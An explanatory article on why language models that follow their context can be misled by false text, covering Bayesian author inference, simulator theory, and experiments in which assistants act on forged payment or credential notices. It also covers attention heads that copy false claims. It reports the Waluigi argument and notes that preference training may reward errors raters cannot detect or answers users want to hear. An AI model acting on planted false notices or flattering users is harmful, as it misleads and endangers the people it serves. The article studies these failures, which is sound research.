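# Why language models that follow their context can be misled by false text

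## What does it mean for a language model to follow its context?

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do programs that summarise search results, answer questions about a document or pay a user's bills. They all base their answers on the text they are given, some of which is false. A fabricated news story or a social media rumour can reach a model through a web search, an uploaded file or the user's own question, and the model may then write as if it were true.

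One explanation is that language models are designed to produce probable continuations of text. The most probable continuation of a false story is often one that fits the story, so the model goes along with it. How much of the problem this explains depends on how the models work and on what "misled" means, since the word covers several different failures.

### Tokens, context and the causal mask

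Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, describe how software first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Preposterous", for example, might become three tokens. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, and for any input it estimates the probability that each token in that vocabulary comes next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, an introduction for general readers, use the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops just before the year. Both "1776" and "1501" would be grammatical there, but a good model gives "1776" a much higher probability.

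The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. Each token it writes therefore becomes part of the input for the next. A model that produces text this way is called autoregressive.

The context is all the input a model has at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation, any documents or search results, and the model's own output so far. The context window is the maximum length of that input. The models in Chang and Bergen's survey were usually trained on inputs of 500 to 2,000 tokens, while the leading models of 2026 accept hundreds of thousands, enough for a long novel. A window that large can hold a lot of material that nobody has checked.

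Inside the model, the processing of each token draws on information from other tokens. Most current language models apply a causal mask to this step, a rule that lets the processing of a token draw on earlier tokens only. Suppose an article opens with a false claim and ends with a correction. When the model processes the opening, the correction has no influence on the result; only the tokens at the end can combine the two. (This is one reason to suspect that the order of the material matters.)

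### Learned knowledge and what the context supplies

A model gets its abilities from pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, and at each position in it the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to mark the sentences as true or false, because the right answer is the next token in the text. Still, good prediction requires some facts, as the 1776 example shows. A model's learned knowledge is what it can state from its weights without using the context.

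After pretraining, developers train a chatbot further on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), and often also by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on which answers people prefer. The model still produces one token at a time, but this training makes the answers of a helpful assistant more likely. A tendency that researchers find in a model that has only been pretrained may therefore be weaker or stronger in a chatbot.

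The context is the other source for an answer, and a model should usually favor it over learned knowledge. Suppose a user pastes in this morning's news report that a town's mayor has resigned and the deputy has taken over, then asks for the mayor's name. The model's training data ended months ago, so from learned knowledge alone it would name the old mayor, but the useful answer is the deputy. Likewise, someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the terms of that contract, not the terms contracts usually have.

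Now suppose that somebody made the report up. The correct answer is now the old mayor, though the question, the text of the report and the model's learned knowledge haven't changed. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context gives one answer and the weights another. Always answering from the context gives the wrong answer when the report is forged, as does always answering from the weights when the report is real. To do well in both cases, a model needs some way to tell good sources from bad ones, and the text about the mayor may not contain enough information for that.

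Context-following is the tendency to produce text that is consistent with the context, whether or not the context is true. That the tendency exists is not in much doubt. Chang and Bergen conclude that what language models write is "generally consistent with any provided input context", and the studies behind this go well beyond subject matter. Ungrammatical input makes ungrammatical output more likely. Models imitate the political leaning and the personality that a prompt implies, and larger autoregressive models are more likely than smaller ones to repeat political views from the prompt. Facts can give way too: in one experiment, placing the single word "Talk?" before "Birds can" was enough to make models fill in "talk". (Those were fill-in-the-blank models, which see the text on both sides of a gap and have no causal mask.)

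The survey mostly covers models without assistant training, and all of them date from early 2023 or before. The finding also has exceptions. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to summarize texts, it shifted the values in them towards American ones, so its training worked against the context even though summarizing a text means following it.

### Misinformation, disinformation and hallucination

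*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. Disinformation is the narrower class of intentional falsehoods. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces as if it were fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) stresses that hallucinations are not intended to deceive.

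These categories overlap, as one of Shao's examples shows. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. The article was a joke, so it was not disinformation. Shao reasonably classes the output as a hallucination, but the model took the claim from a source. A chatbot that invents an academic reference has no such source, and the two errors call for different remedies. Giving a model documents to draw on can reduce invented references, but Shao notes that systems that do this have trouble with conflicting sources and planted documents. Context-following may explain the error about the bees, but it explains much less about the invented reference, unless something earlier in the conversation made that error more likely.

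### Four ways of being misled

Suppose the context contains a forged notice that a university has moved its fee payments to a new bank account. A model could go wrong over this notice in four ways:

1. It continues the false text. Given the first half of the notice, it writes a second half that fits.
2. It states that the claim is true. Asked whether the university has changed its account, it answers yes.
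3. It repeats the claim. Asked to summarise the week's messages, it lists the new account as a plain fact.
4. It acts on the claim. Asked to pay the fees, it sends the money to the new account.

Continuing the text of a forged notice is hardly a failure on its own. A novelist might want the continuation, and the same model could call the notice a forgery if the user asked. A summary is harder to judge. "A notice gives a new account" is accurate, but a summary that drops the attribution and presents the new account as fact is mistaken. Paying the money is the costly error, and a model can make it without saying whether the notice is true.

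For any of these, a researcher has to compare what the model does with and without the false text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, expresses this comparison in symbols. Let x be a question, y an answer and c the accumulated context. The change in stated belief is the shift from p(y | x, ∅), the probabilities of the answers with no added context, to p(y | x, c). Replacing y with an action a, such as a command to a payment program, gives the change in behaviour. Without measuring p(y | x, ∅), a researcher can't tell whether a false answer came from the context or was already in the weights.

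### Measuring stated belief

"Stated belief" here means the answer, rating or probability a model gives when asked whether a claim is true. The term implies nothing about inner conviction.

The simplest measure is a rating scale. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), because a choice between "real" and "fake" would miss gradual changes. In their opening illustration, fabricated evidence raises a model's score for one claim from 1 to 4. A model that distrusts everything will give low scores to true claims as well as false ones, so a sound experiment needs true claims for comparison.

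Another measure is the acceptance rate, the share of trials in which a model endorses a false or unsupported claim. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, ran each model five times on each rumour and counted how often it accepted the rumour. The definition needs to include unsupported claims because the posts in their experiment were individually truthful and only the conclusion lacked support. They asked models whether a feed of posts supported the rumour, while Wan and colleagues asked how credible a claim was given the accompanying evidence. Neither question is quite the same as asking whether the claim is true, so a high score partly reflects how the model read the material supplied.

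Counting yes and no answers hides how close each decision was. Where researchers have access to a model's probabilities, they can use log-odds instead. Hu and colleagues define a belief margin, which amounts to

ln( P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) )

where the two probabilities are those of the model's answering TRUE or FALSE. If TRUE has a probability of 0.9 and FALSE 0.1, the margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. Even odds give 0, and a negative margin favours FALSE. The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithm is the natural one.

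The margin can reveal a larger effect than verdicts alone suggest. In an experiment on six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), Hu and colleagues removed from each feed the post that had most raised a model's belief in the rumour when shown alone. This lowered the margin by 2.73 nats more than removing a random post did, which cut the odds of TRUE by a further factor of about 15. Yet removing the most persuasive post reversed a TRUE verdict in only 15.5% of the feeds, against 4.8% for random removal.

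A closely related measure is P(True), the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes how to compute it from the next-token probabilities, without generating any text, after adding up variants such as "True" and "Yes". The method doesn't work when a model assigns almost no probability to any of these words at the point of measurement, as happened with one model in that study. Outsiders also can't use it on many commercial models, because the companies don't share the necessary probabilities.

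### Why the tests disagree

Researchers can also use probabilities to measure continuation. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements, then compared the probabilities of a true and a false answer as continuations of the same sentence. Some of the models wrote the false answer even though the true one had a higher probability. Comparing two answers does not cover everything a model might write, so a good result does not guarantee that the text users see will be true.

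To measure repetition, somebody has to read the model's text claim by claim. In the same study, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson, but the police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. The researchers asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings, and two annotators labelled the inflated number and the claim of arson arrests separately. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some of those answers no longer included the inflated number, so a test that checked only for the number would have missed them. The model picked up this falsehood from training rather than from its context, but a tester faces the same difficulty in both cases.

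Action is easier to count, since a model either issues the harmful command or does not. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules. Each model first rated a notice on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request and simulated tools for carrying it out. Depending on the model, the models performed the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. Four of the five were fairly small open-weight models. The fifth, Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash, had the lowest rate. It refused every false request for payments or credentials but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 out of 7 on average.

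Four of the models were more likely to act on notices with higher ratings, so we can't conclude that the ratings were meaningless. But the user had asked for the action directly, and assistants are trained to do what users ask. When Kanaan and colleagues instead had the user forward the notice and ask the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions on low-rated notices fell from 67% to 27%. Much of the original failure therefore came from obeying the user rather than accepting the notice. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the vaguer request did not make the models better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones.

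The mismatch can also run in the opposite direction. In another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, eight models trained on false capitals ("The capital of France is Berlin") preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. The researchers then used each model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to choose among eight cards, and this led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. Part of the reason for the gap is that the game tests the fact in a different form, and training on one form of a sentence does not fully carry over to another.

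Asking a model to rate a message's credibility can make it less likely to take harmful actions in response. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating and went straight to the request, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini-3.6-Flash. The rating adds the question of trust to the context that the model continues from. Users seldom ask an assistant to rate a message before acting on it, so experiments that begin with a rating probably make models look safer than they are in use.

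## Why would next-token prediction carry a model along with a false story?

In pretraining, a page of invented news counts as much as a page of an encyclopedia. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fit most of the argument into one sentence. Developers typically train models "to imitate text whether or not it is correct", so a model with false text in front of it should be more likely to predict that the text after it will be false as well. They offered this as an intuition. Written out in full, it takes five steps:

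1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. It does not reward the model for judging whether the text is true.
2. Documents mostly agree with themselves. A page that opens with a false claim usually goes on to support it, because an author with one set of beliefs (or one purpose) wrote the whole page.
3. To predict well, a model therefore has to use the earlier part of a document to estimate what kind of text will follow.
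4. After a false passage, the most probable next sentence is often one that fits the passage, and many of the sentences that fit are false too.
5. A program that generates text by choosing probable tokens will often write such a sentence.

These steps end with a model writing a false sentence. It is much easier to doubt the further step, that the model would tell a user the story is true.

The part about authors comes mainly from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which gives the example of a model that has produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person who believes in sentient rutabagas would say. Accurate botany is an unlikely continuation of that sentence, even though hardly anyone holds this belief and the training data may contain plenty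 of accurate botany. In this example, one unlucky draw misleads the model without anyone trying to deceive it.

In symbols, the probability of a text x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any source of text, including one that only produces true sentences. So writing one token at a time does not by itself favour falsehood. Whether a model favours falsehood depends on the text its probabilities come from, and for a pretrained model that text is human writing, including the false parts.

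### How one false sentence makes another more likely

If a model has to allow for several kinds of author, its prediction is a weighted average:

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(next | z, context) p(z | context)

Here z stands for a kind of author. For each kind, the formula multiplies the probability that such an author would write a given next token by the probability that the author is of that kind, given the text so far. Bayes' rule gives the second probability by multiplying the probability of each kind of author before any text by the probability that such an author would write the text so far, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

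Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two kinds of author. Reliable authors write 90% of documents, and each of their sentences has a 0.02 chance of being false. Fabricators write the other 10%, and each of their sentences has a 0.6 chance of being false. The chance that a document's first sentence is false is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078. Fabricators account for 0.06 of that, so if the first sentence is false, the probability that a fabricator wrote the document rises from 0.1 to 0.06 / 0.078, or about 0.77.

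| False sentences so far | Probability of a fabricator | Chance that the next sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

A single false sentence makes another about six times as likely. More false sentences can hardly raise the chance further, because even a fabricator tells the truth 40% of the time. True sentences lower it, but a reliable author is only 2.45 times as likely as a fabricator to write a true sentence (0.98 against 0.4), whereas a fabricator is 30 times as likely as a reliable author to write a false one. It therefore takes about four true sentences to cancel one false one.

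How strongly a false sentence suggests a fabricator depends on how different the two authors look to the model. If the fabricator wrote false sentences only 6% of the time, the first one would raise the probability of a fabricator to just 0.25, and the next sentence would very probably be true. If a model has learned nothing about the subject, a false sentence may look equally likely to come from either author, so the model can't use it to infer who is writing.

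The example with two authors also leaves out what the next false sentence would be about. That depends on the context as well as the author, z, through p(next | z, context). A fabricator who has just announced that a mayor resigned will probably go on to describe the successor or the scandal behind the resignation, and so will an honest reporter who believed a forged press release. A false story can therefore continue smoothly even when the model gives a reliable author nearly all the probability.

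### Do models really estimate who is writing?

Andreas built a small test of the idea. He generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. One third of the authors believed one set of statements, another third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. He then trained a small network on the articles without telling it who had written what. (It was an LSTM, an older design than the networks in today's chatbots.)

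The articles the network generated contradicted one another, as the originals did, but within an article it tended to keep to one author's beliefs. Of the articles, 31% fitted the first group of authors, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to hold a belief about any particular statement, and that the beliefs belong to the authors it models in a given context.

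Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

A reviewer's opinion is evident in almost every line of a review, but a writer's reliability is harder to detect. Discussions of this problem usually start with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021 about matters on which many people hold false beliefs. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the models of the time repeated human falsehoods and that larger models were generally less truthful. Later work found that truthfulness rose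 again beyond a certain size. The original results fit the claim that pretraining rewards imitation, but they provide little evidence about the effect of context, since no false passage comes before the questions.

Joshi and colleagues propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model can learn to group these sources into a truthful "persona" and untruthful sources into another. They tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023. Before Alpaca began answering a TruthfulQA question, a simple classifier could use the model's internal numbers to predict, with up to about 70% accuracy, whether the answer would be truthful. So the question itself must contain some hint, perhaps in its style or in a false assumption.

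Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that had no facts in common with them. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers cut them to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which the researchers point out is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Still, something shared across topics does seem to affect how truthful the model is, and context can shift it too. Twenty truthful examples in the prompt substantially improved truthfulness with no extra training.

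The closest test of the formula comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant of 2024, up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as a certain personality would, for example a narcissist. Then they measured the probability that its next answer would match. In the terms of the worked example, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

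log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio

Each matching answer adds to the last term. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, rises quickly and levels off. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities on data not used in the fit.

However, the evidence adds up more slowly than it would under Bayes' rule with independent examples. In the formula, N examples count as N^(1−α), where α is fitted to the model's behaviour. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count as ten. Two false sentences practically settle the matter in the worked example, but a real model may need dozens. The experiment concerned personalities rather than news, and the good fit shows that the formula describes the network's behaviour fairly well, not that the network itself carries out Bayes' rule.

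### Simulators

Writers on the forum LessWrong had arrived at a similar view, which they call simulator theory and credit to the pseudonymous writer Janus. According to this theory, a language model simulates whichever process probably produced the text so far, such as a novelist, a politician or a crashing computer, but is not itself any of the characters it writes. The context narrows down which process that could be.

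Cleo Nardo drew an alarming conclusion from it, which *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* summarises. Suppose a chatbot might be either of two characters: Luigi, who behaves well, or Waluigi, who behaves badly but sometimes pretends to be good. Either could behave well, so good behaviour doesn't show which one is present, but only Waluigi would behave badly. Nardo concluded that the chatbot will eventually behave badly and that the model will remain Waluigi from then on.

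The worked example shows how much this conclusion depends on assuming that only fabricators write false sentences. If reliable authors never wrote one, a single falsehood would make it certain that the author was a fabricator, and no number of true sentences could change that. But if 2% of a reliable author's sentences are false, four true sentences can undo the effect of one falsehood. Reliable people do make mistakes, and a model that has learned from their writing should allow for that.

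Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubt that a capable model would simulate only a single author, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. They prefer to think of a model as predicting what a camera will show. If the camera shows a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt can establish only that some text exists, not that it is true. A user who wants a model to rely on a New York Times article can put the words "New York Times" above it, but a forger can put the same words above a fake article.

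On this account, z in the formula should cover the whole situation: the author, the events, and how the text came to be where it is. That includes the case of an honest reporter with a forged press release. A very good predictor, given a fake news story, would therefore also include a hoax among the possible causes.

### False equations and wrong answers

Burns and colleagues, who put this argument most clearly, tested their intuition on six models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models stayed about as accurate, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from 2020, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so they suspect that the unfamiliar format caused the drop rather than the false answers. The experiment therefore gives the argument only weak support.

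In a simpler test, an independent researcher gave GPT-4 a series of false equations like "2+2=9", followed by an unfinished one. The number of false equations ranged from 0 to 1,024, with 100 prompts at each length. Wrong completions rose to 38 in 100 at 32 equations, then fell before returning to 38 at 1,024. The reasoning in the worked example implies that 32 false equations should have left no doubt about what kind of text this was, but GPT-4 still usually gave the right sum.

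However, the experiment's design probably lowered the number of wrong answers. The wrong sums were random, so GPT-4 couldn't predict which one would come next, whereas there was only one right sum. The researcher also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes probable tokens even more probable. If a model gave the right sum a probability of only about a quarter and spread the rest over the wrong sums as the prompts did, it would produce roughly 38 wrong answers in 100. GPT-4 may therefore have given the wrong sums most of the total probability and still written the right one.

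The same researcher's follow-up, *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, avoids both problems. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a temperature of 1, and questions with two options, such as whether apples are red or blue. Each test question followed up to ten others that the assistant appeared to have answered wrongly. The researcher tried ten instructions at the top of the conversation, including "You always answer questions correctly" and a claim that the model had an IQ of 1,000.

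Under seven of the ten instructions, the share of wrong answers barely changed over the first two wrong examples, then rose by about 7 percentage points with each further one, to roughly 70% after ten. That looks much more like the slow accumulation that Bigelow and colleagues describe than Nardo's sudden collapse. Two other instructions, which in effect told the model to stay as right or as wrong as it had been so far, raised the share of wrong answers above 90% after only four examples. The remaining instruction told the model to answer incorrectly, and it did. Flattery about the model's intelligence made no significant difference.

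Ten wrong answers out of ten also form a pattern, and someone who saw them might reasonably conclude that the task was to pick the wrong word. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) at least partly separates following a rule from following falsehood. It tested 11 older models, none larger than 20 billion parameters, on sorting short texts into categories, with up to 40 labeled examples in the prompt. In one version, a fixed rule made every label wrong by giving all texts in one category the label of another. In another, the labels were random.

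With 40 examples, wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule left GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 28 percentage points less accurate than correct labels did. Much of that drop may come from GPT-J learning the rule, which is arguably the correct way to follow the prompt. But random labels, which contain no rule to learn, still lowered its accuracy by 15 points. Wrong examples therefore do seem to cause some harm in themselves, but only about half of the 28-point drop.

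### Continuing a story is not endorsing it

The calculation that makes a second false sentence likely also gives a probability of 0.77 that the fabricator wrote the text. A model that behaves this way has therefore used information that could help expose the story. It may continue the hoax or warn the reader, depending on what sort of text fits the context.

In one of Andreas's samples, from a 2022 GPT-3 model, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber, a demonstration Pat has never seen before. Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the text then says that this is incorrect and explains why. The model gave Pat a false belief because it fit the character, and then stated the correct physics.

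Studies of models' internal processing give some support to the distinction. Halawi and colleagues read off the answer a model would have given partway through its processing. With the wrongly labelled examples, GPT-J's final answers were right 37% of the time, but skipping everything after the 16th layer (layers are successive stages of processing) raised this to 48%. So the model had some information about the right answer, but the later layers overrode it. Accuracy with correct labels was 66%, so skipping layers recovered only about a third of the loss. Burns and colleagues developed a method to read answers from a model's internal numbers. When they applied it to UnifiedQA, the method's accuracy stayed at 82% to 84% while the model's own answers got worse.

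Joshi and colleagues saw the same thing in a more controlled setting. They trained a tiny four-layer model on equations by reliable and unreliable authors, who attached different meanings to the same symbols. When an unfinished equation came from an unreliable author, the researchers could still recover the right answer from the model's internal numbers at least 92% of the time. When it came from a reliable author, they could usually recover the wrong answer too. The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the author. This model is much simpler than a chatbot reading the news, so the result may not carry over.

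When a user asks an assistant whether the forged notice about the university's bank account is genuine, two authors are involved, the notice's writer and the assistant. False sentences in the notice are evidence that its writer is a fabricator, but not that the assistant is one. A model that keeps the two apart can answer that the notice is fake. Next-token prediction would favour that answer, since careful people who spot a forgery usually call it one.

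This may also explain why the GPT-3.5 experiment had such a large effect. There the wrong answers sat in the assistant's own turns, so they were evidence about the very author whose next words the model had to predict. A false news article in a user's message is a different case, and results from one don't carry over to the other without further testing. (An assistant's real mistakes, which also end up in its context, are closer to the experiment.)

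The distinction is less reassuring when the forgery is good. If the notice reads exactly like a real one, a model has no evidence that it is forged and will probably answer that the account has changed. A careful human clerk with nothing else to go on would make the same mistake, so it is hard to blame next-token prediction for it. The argument matters most in the cases in between, where a model has learned enough to identify the story as doubtful but the context still pulls it towards the false answer.

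### What assistant training changes

All five steps describe a pretrained model, but almost nobody checks the news with one. Assistant training changes which text is probable, so the argument may not hold for assistants. Hubinger and colleagues think that prediction describes pretrained models well, but are uncertain whether it is the best description of models after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

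One possibility is that this training just makes bad authors less likely from the start. Suppose it cuts the prior probability of a fabricator from 0.1 to 0.001. In the worked example, one false sentence would then raise that probability to only 0.03, but a second would raise it to 0.47 and a third to 0.96. The hundredfold reduction would delay the rise by only one or two sentences. The GPT-3.5 experiment, where little changed over the first two wrong answers, is quite consistent with this explanation.

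The other possibility is that an assistant stops predicting a character and answers from what it has learned. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tried to distinguish these possibilities using an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025. The researchers wrote documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief, for example about the chemistry of lipoic acid, and that the belief is false. A model that predicts what "Qwen3" would say should repeat the error. With up to 30,000 tokens of these documents in its context, Qwen3-32B agreed that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not state it as fact. But training the model on the documents had a moderate effect, which was smaller when the error could hurt a user.

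The researchers had thought a much stronger effect plausible, and they regard this as a negative result for the idea that the model merely predicts its character. The finding is only indirect evidence about false news, because the documents included the truth alongside the error, which a hoax never does.

Training on human preferences doesn't aim directly at truth either. Burns and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for answers people rate highly may learn to produce errors that the raters can't detect. So assistant training may make a model less likely to follow a false context, but in some conversations it may also make the model more likely to say what the user would like to hear.

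### Is reading in order the problem?

People often blame a simpler limitation, that a model reads a text one word at a time and can't go back. The GDELT Project's blog post *Complex & Ambiguous Phrasing, Re-Reading & LLMs' Inability To Conceptually Reason* argues that models cannot re-read an ambiguous passage in a news story, and that journalism's compressed prose makes the problem worse.

In ordinary use, a model can't take back a token it has written. It handles the prompt differently, processing all the tokens in parallel, layer by layer, subject to the causal mask. Each token of the answer can then draw directly on any part of an article in the prompt, so in a sense the model rereads the whole article each time it writes a word.

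The causal mask may give some parts of a text more influence than others, but that doesn't explain why a false text would be persuasive at all. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in front of the question, only UnifiedQA lost much accuracy. UnifiedQA reads its input in both directions, so the causal mask did not cause the drop.

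## What happens inside a model when a text contradicts what it has learned?

Suppose a prompt reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The context favours "Rome" as the next word, but the model's weights favour "Paris". Researchers can inspect every step of an open-weight model's calculation, so they can trace both answers through it, at least for sentences this short.

### How each answer reaches the end of the sentence

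A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the update as

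x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where x^l is the list after layer l, a^l is what attention adds and m^l is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token (here the second "in") into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The score for "Rome" comes mainly from copying. Attention in each layer consists of several parallel heads, which draw on different earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same text and raise its score. "The Eiffel Tower is in" occurred once before, followed by "Rome", so these heads raise the score for "Rome". They would do the same with made-up words, because copying doesn't require knowledge of towers or cities.

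The model takes more steps to produce "Paris". According to earlier work that Ortu and colleagues summarise, MLPs in the early layers add facts about a subject to the numbers for the subject's own tokens. The numbers for "Tower" might come to include information about Paris, iron and tourism. Attention in the later layers then selects the information that fits the sentence, in this case the city, and moves it to the final token.

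Real questions rarely repeat a passage word for word, so a model also needs to find the relevant statement. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear" and found that the models' internal numbers after a question mostly reflected the position of the relevant fact in the list, rather than the name in the question. Zhou then computed the average difference in these numbers between questions about different positions, and added it to the model's numbers on a new list of four facts. This made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the fact at the chosen position in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. None of these facts contradicted anything the models had learned, so the experiment tests only how they read from the context.

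### Adding the contributions

The difference between two scores determines the ratio of the probabilities:

P(Rome) / P(Paris) = e^(score of Rome − score of Paris)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying raises this difference by 3 nats and recall lowers it by 2. The result is +1, so "Rome" is about 2.7 (e) times as probable as "Paris". If no other word is likely, the probability of "Rome" is 2.7 / 3.7, or about 73%.

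| Case | Copying | Recall | Difference | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | +3 | −2 | +1 | 73% |
| The model never learned where the tower is | +3 | 0 | +3 | 95% |
| Copying is half as strong | +1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Recall is twice as strong | +3 | −4 | −1 | 27% |

A program that always picks the most probable token would write "Rome" every time in the first two cases and never in the last two. Fairly small changes inside a model can therefore produce large changes in its answers. The sum has no separate term for whether the passage is reliable, so if a source's unreliability affects the answer, it has to do so by weakening copying or strengthening recall.

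The arithmetic is a simplification. Each layer works on what the earlier layers have produced, so changing one contribution can change others further on.

### Turning individual heads up and down

Ortu and colleagues looked for the two routes in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. They used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 scored the false answer above the true one in 96% of them. The researchers calculated how much each part of the network added to the scores of "Google" and "Apple". The first five layers made almost no difference to the balance between the two. In the later layers, attention affected it more than the MLPs did, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect.

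Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against the false answer. They drew mainly on the word "Google" and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple" from the model's internal representation of "iPhone". When the model answered "Apple", it did so largely because these heads suppressed copying.

The researchers then made these two heads give the false word five times as much weight, and true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, raised true answers from 30% to 50%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and the answers changed.

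Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found some weaknesses. Without the false sentence, GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so there may have been no conflict to study in nearly half of them. Many product names also contained the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". The main result still held for prompts that GPT-2 could answer correctly, where the intervention raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also reproduced the finding that changing the strength of attention heads shifts the answers.

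Replacing "Redefine", which could be read as asking for the false answer, with "Verify" or "Fact Check" left true answers at 3% to 4%. Turning the unfinished sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised them to about half, without any change to GPT-2's heads. Much of the original failure came from GPT-2 repeating a sentence that had just appeared.

Combining the question with the stronger heads left only 175 false answers among 4,329 prompts. But on more than 1,300 prompts, the model now gave a word other than "Apple" or "Google", as one would expect if the heads suppress the copied word without supplying the true one.

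The method worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether newer models use more heads to choose between the answers or the method missed the heads that do this.

In the same early line of research, Halawi and colleagues experimented with wrongly labelled examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) credits them with identifying attention heads that promote wrong predictions. Attention carries the false material forward both when a model copies a city from a sentence and when it copies a labelling rule from forty examples.

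### Is copying easier to start than to stop?

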